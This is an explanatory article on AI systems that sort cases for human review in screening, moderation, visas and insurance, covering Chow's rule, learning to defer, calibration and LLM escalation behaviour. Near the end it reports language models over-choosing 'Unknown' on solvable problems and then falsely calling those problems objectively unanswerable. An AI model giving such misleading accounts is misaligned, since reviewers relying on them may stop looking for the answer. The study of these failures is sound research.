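# Limiting AI to triage labels instead of verdicts in consequential decisions

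## What a triage-only design is

A triage-only design is a workflow in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system may sort cases but may not decide the ambiguous ones. The system labels each case clearly positive, clearly negative or ambiguous. Cases with either clear label form the clear bin, and the rest form the ambiguous bin. A human reviewer issues the verdict on each ambiguous case. A verdict is the decision that takes effect for the person concerned, such as a diagnosis, the removal of a post or the refusal of a loan. Escalation means sending a case to a reviewer for a verdict. Hospitals, social media platforms, insurers and immigration departments use such workflows, but they differ considerably in what they let the system do with the clear cases.

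### One mammogram, three bins

In the German breast screening programme, a clinic takes four X-ray images of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague in a consensus conference. The verdict is whether to recall the woman for further tests, which the programme does if the suspicion remains after the conference.

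From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 German sites could add a commercial AI system, Vara MG, to this routine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women screened there during that period. The system uses two sets of models, which score each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). The developers tuned the set that picks out normal examinations to miss as few cancers as possible. They tuned the set that picks out highly suspicious examinations to avoid false alarms. A cut-off on each score produces the bins.

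The software put a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist on the 56.7% of examinations it classified as clearly normal. A radiologist still opened the images, for a median of 16 seconds. The software scored another 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious but showed nothing at first. An alert marking the suspect region appeared only if the radiologist called the examination unsuspicious, and the radiologist then had to accept or reject it. Those cases took a median of 99 seconds. The remaining 42% or so carried no tag, and radiologists read them unaided in a median of 30 seconds.

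Radiologists gave the verdict in all three bins, so they were able to find 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations the AI had tagged normal. The AI's alerts also led them to diagnose 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% above that of the comparison group, against 17.6% in the actual study. The software's scores, cut-offs and tag are the same in this scenario, but the normal tag becomes the final decision. The 20 cancers that radiologists using the AI viewer found in examinations tagged normal would have been missed at that screening.

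### Three designs that share the name

It helps to give these designs separate names, because the current vocabulary does not distinguish them. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed "decision referral" for a system that handles high-certainty examinations automatically and refers the uncertain ones to a radiologist. Eisemann and colleagues use the same term for a study in which radiologists read every examination.

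In an *ordering design*, the AI arranges the work and a person decides every case. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes software that ranks posts so that reviewers first see the most serious ones, such as those related to terrorism or suicide, and rule-breaking posts that are spreading fast. *Uses of technology across the department*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes tools that only assign study-permit applications to officers, based on properties of the file. The design in the German study is also of this kind, but it adds an alert.

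In a *closing design*, the AI issues the verdict in clear cases and escalates the rest. Content moderation at scale works this way. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company's systems remove most violating posts automatically and pass other suspected violations to review teams. Meta's *How review teams work* describes bullying as a typical candidate for escalation, because whether a remark is bullying often depends on how two people know each other. Medical researchers have mostly tested closing designs in simulations. The review article *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes one in which radiologists read only the moderate-risk examinations, while normal ones went unread and suspicious ones led straight to recall, reducing radiologists' workload by 62.6%.

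In a *one-way design*, the AI may close cases in one direction only. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June 2026, applies this to prior authorization, the insurer's advance consent to a treatment. It allows algorithms to approve requests but not to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. Four other states passed bills against denial by AI in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Canada follows the same pattern for visitor visas. Software can approve the eligibility part of a routine application, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. IRCC (2022) stated that only an officer can refuse a visitor visa and that the system never recommends refusal. For the electronic travel authorization, a lighter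 entry permit, the software issues some final approvals itself.

Rule-out, the practice of closing clearly negative cases without human review, is also a one-way design, and the German what-if scenario is an example. If an insurer's algorithm wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for it, but if a screening algorithm wrongly closes a mammogram, the woman goes home with an undetected cancer. Limiting an algorithm to one direction therefore doesn't guarantee safety, which also depends on who bears the errors in that direction.

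The table shows who issues the verdict in each bin. In the insurance row, "positive" means that the request qualifies for approval.

| Design | Clearly negative | Ambiguous | Clearly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering (German screening as run) | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Closing (simulated screening with automatic recall) | AI | Reviewer | AI |
| One-way, approvals only (prior authorization in Washington State) | Reviewer | Reviewer | AI |
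| One-way, rule-out (German what-if scenario) | AI | Reviewer | Reviewer |

Wherever "AI" appears in the table, the label is itself a verdict. A closing design restricts the machine only in the ambiguous bin, so "triage" describes only part of what it does. The same model can be used in any row. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. The design consists of those downstream rules, which an institution can change without changing the model.

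A low-priority label can also decide the outcome of a case if reviewers never reach the bottom of the queue. In March 2020 Facebook, short of moderators, warned that some reported posts would get no human review, and the practice continued after the pandemic emergency. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that when automated tools rated a report as lower risk, the user who filed it was still getting a message that the company had been unable to review it.

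### The shared terms

A **threshold** is the confidence below which the system escalates a case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets it at 75% for a workflow in which a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation. Screening software usually sets cut-offs on a suspicion score instead, for the same purpose.

**Coverage** is the share of all cases that the AI places in the clear bin, and **selective risk** is the error rate among those cases. Both come from the study of selective classification, meaning classifiers that may abstain. In the notation of *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), let *g(x)* be 1 if the system keeps case *x* and 0 if it abstains, let *f(x)* be its label and *Y* the truth, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

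$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}.$$

A Norwegian example illustrates both coverage and selective risk. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* considers a programme that closes every examination with an AI score of 1 to 5 without a radiologist reading it. This would remove 55,150 of 99,489 examinations from the radiologists' workload, a coverage of 55.4%. Radiologists had detected cancer in 15 of those examinations, which gives a selective risk of about 0.03%. Those 15 cases are also 2.2% of the 688 cancers found by the screening. The 0.03% and 2.2% figures are both correct but give very different impressions of the system. Neither includes cancers that the radiologists also missed.

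Raising coverage usually raises selective risk. If the Norwegian programme closed cases with scores 1 to 7 as well, coverage would rise to 70.8% and the number of cancers in the clear bin to 21. Engineers often choose the coverage they want first and then look for the threshold that produces it, a step that *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls coverage-calibration.

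**Calibration** ordinarily means agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, the cases it gives 90% confidence turn out right 90% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the escalation decisions of one language model, Mixtral 8x7B, implied it was right 97% of the time, while none of the eight models they tested averaged above 80%. When a model is that overconfident, a 90% confidence threshold doesn't ensure 90% accuracy.

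**Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases a system was tuned on and the cases it is now used on. A change of equipment can cause it even when the patients are similar. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 Swiss mammograms, with the same cut-off score of 23 out of 100 for every machine. The algorithm flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines and caught 90.5% of the cancers, compared with 5.0% and 65.7% for Philips machines. The women were of similar age and breast density. According to an executive of the algorithm's manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic equipment.

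Time can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography system silently alongside the normal service in London in 2023, using a threshold based on 2016 data. The AI marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks.

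### Reasons for the restriction, and doubts about it

Legislators mostly give accountability as their reason, since a named physician can answer for a coverage refusal in a way that software cannot. The Washington State Legislature wrote that it is not always clear who decides on coverage, and that it wants licensed professionals to remain responsible for those decisions.

In medicine, the argument starts from a shortage of experts. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* points out that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. Radiologists therefore spend most of their screening time on healthy women, while the number of new radiologists lags behind the volume of images. On this view, a triage-only design lets the machine take the easy cases so that people have more time for the hard ones.

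A related argument is that human review is worth the reviewer's time when a mistake would be serious, but may not be when it would be minor. A one-way design applies this idea crudely, by letting the machine make only the kind of mistake the institution thinks it can tolerate.

Meta also wrote in 2022 that reviewers tend to make better decisions than its technology when a case is highly ambiguous or nuanced. That can stop being true as the technology improves. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", credits the newer systems with a better grasp of context and slang, and leaves to people the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final appeals against the disabling of an account. The test for escalating a case to a person thus shifts partly from ambiguity to impact. The two tests can select different cases, since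 an ambiguous post may have very little impact.

The first doubts about this design concern the cases labeled clear. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure. Once people stop reading the clear cases, nobody routinely finds the errors in them. The German researchers could count 45 cancers among the cases tagged "normal" only because radiologists were still reading them.

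People can also game the labels. A scammer who learns what the software treats as harmless can aim for that label and avoid human review. Meta says that people will keep trying to evade its technology.

Reviewers may also simply follow the label. Psychologists call uncritical reliance on a machine's output automation bias, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may even make good use of it by discouraging needless recalls. It could also discourage necessary ones. Canadian visa applicants raise a similar complaint. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study according to which automated triage shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. If so, the sorting can heavily influence decisions even when an officer issues every refusal, as the department promises.

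### When the sorter is a language model

The description so far assumes a score and a cut-off, but an agent built on a large language model may have neither. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models such as GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 a case, for example a loan application, and asked for a prediction. They then showed the model its own prediction and asked whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In such a workflow, the ambiguous bin is an option written into the prompt, and a case goes into it when the model answers that the case should be escalated.

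A threshold still exists in a sense, but the institution has to find it by experiment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a given kind of prediction tends to be, varied that figure, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. For two models the estimate was above 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate more often than not even when certain to be right. Switching models without changing the prompt could therefore put almost no cases in the ambiguous bin, or most of them.

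*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes some abuse-detection systems in which a small, fast model handles most posts and passes ambiguous ones, such as sarcasm or culturally specific insults, to a language model. The workflow remains triage-only if the language model just adds a label before a person decides. It is no longer triage-only if the language model's answer takes effect, because the posts that the first model escalates don't reach a human reviewer.

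## When escalation lowers the cost of errors

Sending a case to a reviewer takes time and money, while closing it automatically takes almost none of either but can cause harm if the label is wrong. If an institution can put a number on the expense of a review and the harm from an error, and if the model's confidence is accurate, it can calculate which cases are worth escalating.

### Chow's rule

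The calculation goes back to early machines for reading printed characters, which had to handle worn print and noise in their own components. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading as a decision problem in which each outcome has a cost and the best system has the lowest expected cost. The machine could also reject a character instead of guessing.

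Let $p$ be the probability that the model's label is right, $c_e$ the cost of an error and $c_r$ the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers never err. Closing the case costs $(1-p)c_e$ on average, and escalating it costs $c_r$. Escalation is cheaper when $c_r < (1-p)c_e$, which rearranges to

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

This is the simplest form of Chow's rule. If even a correct automatic decision has a cost, the institution subtracts it from both other costs before taking the ratio, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) explains.

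Suppose an institution has 10,000 cases, a review costs 5 and an error costs 100. The threshold is then 95%. The model's confidence is 99% in 7,000 cases, 90% in 2,000 and 60% in 1,000, and these figures match how often it is right. Closing a case without review costs 1 on average in the 99% group, 10 in the 90% group and 40 in the 60% group, so only the 99% group is cheaper to close than to review. Closing those 7,000 cases and escalating the other 3,000 costs 22,000 in total. Reviewing everything would cost 50,000, and closing everything would cost 67,000.

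With two possible labels, the rule produces the three bins of a triage-only design. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of the probability that a case is positive. With $c = c_r/c_e$, a case is clearly positive if that probability is above $1-c$, clearly negative if it is below $c$, and ambiguous in between. In the example, the cut-offs are 95% and 5%. The exact probability doesn't matter as long as it falls on the correct side of the cut-off, so fairly imprecise estimates for easy cases do no harm.

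The width of the ambiguous bin therefore depends on the costs of reviews and errors. If a review cost 50 instead of 5, the two cut-offs would meet at 50% and the bin would vanish, because the likelier of two labels is always right at least half the time. The bin also becomes lopsided when the two kinds of error have different costs. If a missed cancer costs 10,000, a needless recall costs 50 and a review still costs 5, closing a case as negative makes sense only when the probability of cancer is below 5/10,000, or 0.05%, while an automatic recall makes sense above 90%. One-way designs are the extreme case, in which one of the automatic verdicts is removed.

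Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Each further rejection prevents fewer errors than the one before, according to the summary of Chow's result in *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015). In the example, escalating the 60% group avoids 400 model errors, or 0.4 per review, compared with 0.1 per review for the 90% group and 0.01 for the 99% group.

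Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. An institution with accurate confidence scores could therefore work out that its clear bin contains about 70 errors without opening any cases. But if the scores are inaccurate, the same calculation gives false reassurance.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty to each rejection, regardless of what happens next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the decision to escalate also depends on how well the reviewer would handle the case. They proved that this reduces to the older approach when the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

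To derive the new rule, let $e(x)$ be the probability that the reviewer gets case $x$ wrong. Escalation now costs $c_r + e(x)c_e$, so it is worthwhile when

$$p(x) < 1 - e(x) - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

For escalation to lower the total cost, the reviewer's accuracy must exceed the model's by more than the ratio of review cost to error cost. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for any measure of loss. If reviews cost nothing, the rule reduces to the one derived in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), which escalates whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed review cost to a weighted error cost, which is the form used here.

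Suppose the reviewers in the example err 4% of the time. Each review then costs 5 for the work and 4 for expected errors, so the threshold falls from 95% to 91%. The 90% group is still barely worth escalating, because closing a case in that group costs 10 and reviewing it costs 9.

| Policy | Errors by the model | Errors by reviewers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 670 | 0 | 67,000 |
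| Escalate the 60% group | 270 | 40 | 36,000 |
| Escalate the 60% and 90% groups | 70 | 120 | 34,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 400 | 90,000 |

Reviewing every case is the most expensive policy and causes more than twice as many errors as the best policy. On the 7,000 clear cases, reviewers would make 280 mistakes, compared with 70 for the model.

That comparison assumes that reviewers err equally often on every kind of case, which is unlikely because cases that confuse the model may well confuse people too. The 90% group is worth escalating only if reviewers err on fewer than 5% of its cases, and the 60% group only if they err on fewer than 35%. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Such cases would usually go to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's answer.

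Here learning to defer conflicts with the triage-only design. If reviewers got 40% of the hardest 1,000 cases wrong, reviewing them would cost 45 each and closing them 40, so the cheapest policy would let the model issue verdicts at 60% confidence, which a triage-only design forbids. Keeping a person in charge of those cases would cost the institution an extra 5,000, which it might accept for accountability. Bias raises a similar problem. Madras and colleagues argue that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model should escalate that group's cases less often.

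Learning to defer can also change how developers train the model. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple model trained on everyone may fit neither group well. If the developers train the model and the escalation rule together, the model can fit the other group more closely because the expert handles the first. Their method adds "defer" to the list of possible labels and rewards the system for choosing it on training cases that the expert got right. It needs a record of the expert's past decisions alongside the correct answers.

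A harder problem is that reviewers often have information the model lacks, such as a doctor's memory of the patient. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that the escalation rule achieves the lowest possible error only if it can identify exactly which cases the human would handle better. When that depends on information the system lacks, some loss is generally unavoidable.

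The 90% group can illustrate this loss. Suppose that for half of its cases reviewers have a document that settles the matter, so they never err, and that they err on 12% of the other half. The ideal policy escalates the first half at a cost of 5 per case and closes the second half at 10 per case. The software cannot tell the halves apart, so it uses the average reviewer error of 6%. That puts the cost of a review at 11, more than the cost of closing a case, so the software closes all 2,000 cases, which costs 5,000 more than the ideal policy. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out the paradox that software with enough information about the reviewer to avoid such losses might have absorbed so much of the reviewer's knowledge that the reviewer was no longer needed.

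### When accuracy falls and confidence does not

All the costs so far depend on accurate confidence scores. Suppose the cases change, and the model is now right on only 90% of the 7,000 cases to which it still assigns 99% confidence. The clear bin then contains 700 errors instead of 70, and the total cost rises from 34,000 to 97,000, which is more than the cost of reviewing everything. The escalation rate stays at 30% because it depends only on the stated confidence.

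Most of this increase would have happened anyway. Every group is now below the 91% threshold, so the best available policy is to review everything, which costs 90,000. The failure to escalate therefore accounts for only 7,000 of the extra 63,000. But this share grows quickly if accuracy in the clear bin falls further. At 80%, the triage workflow costs 167,000, while full review still costs 90,000. Escalation can cap the damage from a failing model only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

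The reviewers' own records wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they see the same 3,000 cases as before and overturn the same proportion of the model's labels. To find the problem, someone has to read a sample of the clear cases. A sample of 200 would cost 1,000 and contain about 2 model errors before the change and 20 after it. The reviewers' own mistakes would make the change somewhat harder to detect. If there are two possible labels and the reviewers' errors are independent of the model's, they would disagree with the model on about 10 of the 200 cases before the change and about 26 after it.

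### What a constant bias does

A simpler fault is overstating the model's accuracy by the same amount in every case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write the stated confidence as $\hat{p} = p + \mu$, where $p$ is the true accuracy and $\mu$ the bias. A system with threshold $\tau^*$ escalates when $p + \mu < \tau^*$, which is the same as $p < \tau^* - \mu$. The actual threshold is therefore lower by $\mu$ than the one the institution believes it is using. With the threshold at 91% and an overconfidence of 5 points, the system escalates only cases in which the model's true accuracy is below 86%.

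To see why this raises costs, let $f(p)$ be the density of cases with accuracy $p$, and let $r$ be the full cost of a review, which is 9 in the example. The expected cost per case at threshold $\tau$ is

$$C(\tau) = \int_0^\tau r f(p)\,dp + \int_\tau^1 (1-p)c_e f(p)\,dp,$$

and its derivative is $C'(\tau) = f(\tau)\,[r - (1-\tau)c_e]$. Below $\tau^* = 1 - r/c_e$ the derivative is negative, and above it the derivative is positive. Cost is therefore lowest at $\tau^*$, and it rises with the size of the bias in either direction, provided there are cases for the shifted threshold to misplace.

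Small biases do little harm when cases are spread evenly around the threshold. Wrongly closing a case whose accuracy is a distance $s$ below $\tau^*$ adds only $s\,c_e$ to the expected loss, compared with reviewing it. Summed over the affected cases, this comes to roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}c_e f(\tau^*)\mu^2$ per case, so doubling the bias quadruples the loss.

When many cases share the same score, the cost jumps instead. In the example, overconfidence of 2 points lifts the 90% group to a stated 92%, above the threshold, and the total rises from 34,000 to 36,000. Underconfidence raises the total far more once it is large enough to send the clear cases to review. At 9 points, the 99% group drops to a stated 90%, so every case goes to review and the total is 90,000.

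An institution can easily correct a constant bias, once someone has measured it, by moving the threshold by the same amount. That doesn't work if the bias varies, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found it does between tasks for some language models. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimated probabilities stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help when the error differs between classes, but they cannot distinguish good predictions from bad ones that have the same class and score.

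### Ranking and calibration

Calibration and ranking both matter when a confidence score is used for triage. A model is well calibrated if its scores are accurate, and it ranks well if the cases it is more likely to get right have higher scores. A model can have either property without the other.

The model in the example is right on 93.3% of all 10,000 cases, so a score of 93.3% for every case would be perfectly calibrated. It would also be useless for triage, because every case would pass the 91% threshold and the total cost would be 67,000, the same as with no escalation. Suppose instead that the scores for the three groups are 99.9%, 99% and 95%. These scores are badly overconfident, and at the 91% threshold they also lead to a cost of 67,000. But they still rank the groups correctly, so raising the threshold to 99.5% restores the best result of 34,000.

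Recalibrating the score does not fix a bad ranking. Suppose 500 of the hard cases, on which the model is right 60% of the time, swap scores with 500 of the easiest ones. The model is now right on 96.2% of the cases with the top score. The developers can recalibrate that score so that it accurately reads 96.2% instead of 99%, but the same 7,000 cases still have it, including the 500 hard ones. The workflow costs 53,500 both before and after the correction, and no choice of threshold brings the cost lower.

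Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the general argument. Many calibration methods apply a function $\phi$ to the score $s(x)$ that never reverses the order of two cases. If $\phi$ is strictly increasing, $s(x) \geq t$ holds exactly when $\phi(s(x)) \geq \phi(t)$, so at any given coverage the system closes the same cases and makes the same errors as it did before calibration. Some methods make the selection worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives one value to a whole range of scores, so the choice among the tied cases is effectively random.

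Calibration still matters when an institution derives its threshold from costs, because Chow's rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs and so needs accurate probabilities. If the institution instead fixes the share of cases it reviews in advance, such as the least certain 30%, only the ranking of cases by certainty matters.

The most common correction, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can reorder some cases, but only when there are more than two possible labels, and Rabanser and Papernot report that the resulting improvements are real but small. They tested it with three neural networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration, but the networks' rankings remained about as far from perfect as before. Averaging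 five independently trained networks reduced that distance the most.

Perfect ranking would mean closing every case the model gets right and escalating only the 670 it gets wrong, for a total of about 6,000 in the example. Part of the gap between that figure and 34,000 may be unavoidable, because some outcomes can't be predicted from the information in the file. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved.

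### What to do when the queue is full

The rules above assume that a reviewer is available for every case worth escalating. Chow's 1957 paper also covers fixing the rejection rate and minimizing errors within it. The best policy is then to escalate the least certain cases first until review capacity runs out, provided reviewers are about equally good at all of them.

In the example, the first 1,000 reviews save 31 each, because they replace an expected cost of 40 with one of 9. The next 2,000 save only 1 each. An institution that can do only 1,000 reviews therefore has a total cost of 36,000, which is 2,000 above the optimum. With only 500 reviews, the total rises to 51,500. Reviewing a case from the 90% group while one from the 60% group is left unreviewed adds 30 to the total.

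In practice the cases arrive one by one, and nobody knows what will come next. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. In their setting the experts are always right, the queue has a maximum length, and each waiting question costs something in every round. Escalating a question has a marginal cost $M_t(b)$ that depends on the time $t$ and the backlog $b$. It consists of the review fee plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one more question to the queue. The threshold becomes

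$$\tau_t(b) = 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule with an escalation penalty that changes with the backlog. When the queue is full, cases can't be escalated, and the model's answer stands regardless of its confidence.

As a simplified example, suppose waiting costs 0.1 per case per round, reviewers finish one case every two rounds on average, and no further cases arrive. A case that joins the queue behind $b$ others waits about $2(b+1)$ rounds, which adds $0.2(b+1)$ to the cost of reviewing it. In the running example, where a review already costs 9, closing a case from the 90% group becomes cheaper than escalating it once more than four cases are waiting. For the 60% group, the threshold is 154 cases. Whether a case gets a human verdict or an automatic one can therefore depend on how many others are waiting.

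This is a serious problem for a triage-only design, because the cost-minimizing rule lets the model decide ambiguous cases when there are too many for the reviewers. An institution that wants to keep the restriction has to let cases wait, hire more reviewers or adopt a safe default, all of which have drawbacks. Rushing the reviewers has drawbacks too, since tired people may err more than 4% of the time.

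The queue also limits what the institution can learn. Saketos and colleagues assume that the system learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the question. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy at a certain confidence level, it stops escalating those questions and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so it escalates more at the start, while still taking the backlog into account. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions and a small Qwen model, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered every question before the next round, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower.

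## How language models use an "unsure" option

How often a language model answers "escalate", "unknown" or "not enough information" depends on how hard the case is, but also on which model is used, how the prompt is worded and what other answers are available.

### Inferring a threshold from behavior

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju built their tests from recorded human behavior. The models had to predict whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender accepted a loan application, whether crowd workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. An answer counted as correct if it matched the record, so a correct loan prediction was not necessarily a sound lending decision.

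In their two-turn protocol, the model first makes a prediction and then decides whether to implement it or escalate. Along with the case, it reads a sentence on how well a simple rule predicts such cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The researchers used 250 cases per condition and measured the escalation rate at each level of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to these rates and took the accuracy at which the fitted escalation rate reaches 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

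All eight models escalated less overall as accuracy rose, but their thresholds, which ranged from 53% to above 100%, did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, had a threshold of 56%, and its 397-billion-parameter relative had a threshold of 81%, while the smaller of OpenAI's two models had the higher threshold. A single threshold also describes some models poorly, because several escalated more often at certain higher accuracies than at lower ones.

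To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the sentence about accuracy and measured the escalation rate again. They then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. For example, if a model escalates 30% of cases without the sentence and 30% when the sentence gives an accuracy of 85%, its self-estimate is 85%. The self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

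A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be close to correct on average but far too high or too low for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. A lender using this model would pay for needless reviews, and a moderation team would receive too few cases to review.

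This method infers a model's belief from its behavior, so a model that escalates for some other reason, such as the subject matter, will look underconfident. In an additional test on whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, the models escalated 68% to 100% of cases, and information about accuracy made little difference.

### What prompts and training change

An obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad mistakes are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt stating that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation. Under that weighting, the model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. They then counted how often two models made the better choice by this standard, with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

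| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the cost hardly helped unless the model also reasoned. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and these effects canceled out. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, so gaps of a few points in the table mean little.

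*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that write software. The models were instructed to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know". When the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, the model OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for the sum instead. The study gives examples but no failure rate, so it shows only that such an instruction can fail.

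Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that apply Chow's rule by taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and escalating if the result exceeds 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of the training.

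Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the score fell from 100% to about 84%. The model went through the same steps but made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. The 84% is an average over cost ratios from 2 to 50, and the high ratios raise it. At a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so any invented figure in that range leads to escalation, which is nearly always correct. At a ratio of 4 the score was between 48% and 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The training taught the model to apply an accuracy figure, but the institution still has to supply the right one for each kind of case.

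### A third option on a yes-or-no question

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave 1,000 logic problems to three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each problem listed some facts and a conclusion, which the model had to judge true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the problems the models had answered "Unknown", the models got about 66% of them right.

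The models chose the third option almost as often when it was labeled "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues call this effect abstention inflation and argue that training has led models to reproduce the surface pattern of abstaining.

The results look better for triage, because the option did separate harder cases from easier ones. Guessing would get 50% right, so a model could score 66% on these problems by knowing the answers to about a third of them and guessing the rest. That score is well below the 79% the models got on all the problems without the option. On the problems they still answered when "Unknown" was available, they were right about 91% of the time, based on the study's averages. In the previous section's cost example, a group of cases with 66% accuracy should go to a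 reviewer.

The number of escalations is the bigger problem. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" for 69% of the problems in one of the two datasets, which would be more than most review teams could handle. The models' explanations can also mislead reviewers. When asked why they had abstained, the models labeled the problem objectively unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. A reviewer who read that about a solvable case might stop looking for the answer. The datasets may partly explain these results, since "Unknown" is the correct label in them when the facts don't settle a conclusion. The models chose it far more often for problems of that type.

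When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points. Difficulty doesn't explain why the option had a larger effect on true-or-false problems. GPT-5.4-nano got only 51% of the questions right on a multiple-choice logic exam and chose "Unknown" for 5.6% of them. On an easier set of true-or-false problems, it got 84% right but chose "Unknown" for 22%. Labeling the true-or-false options A, B and C made little difference.

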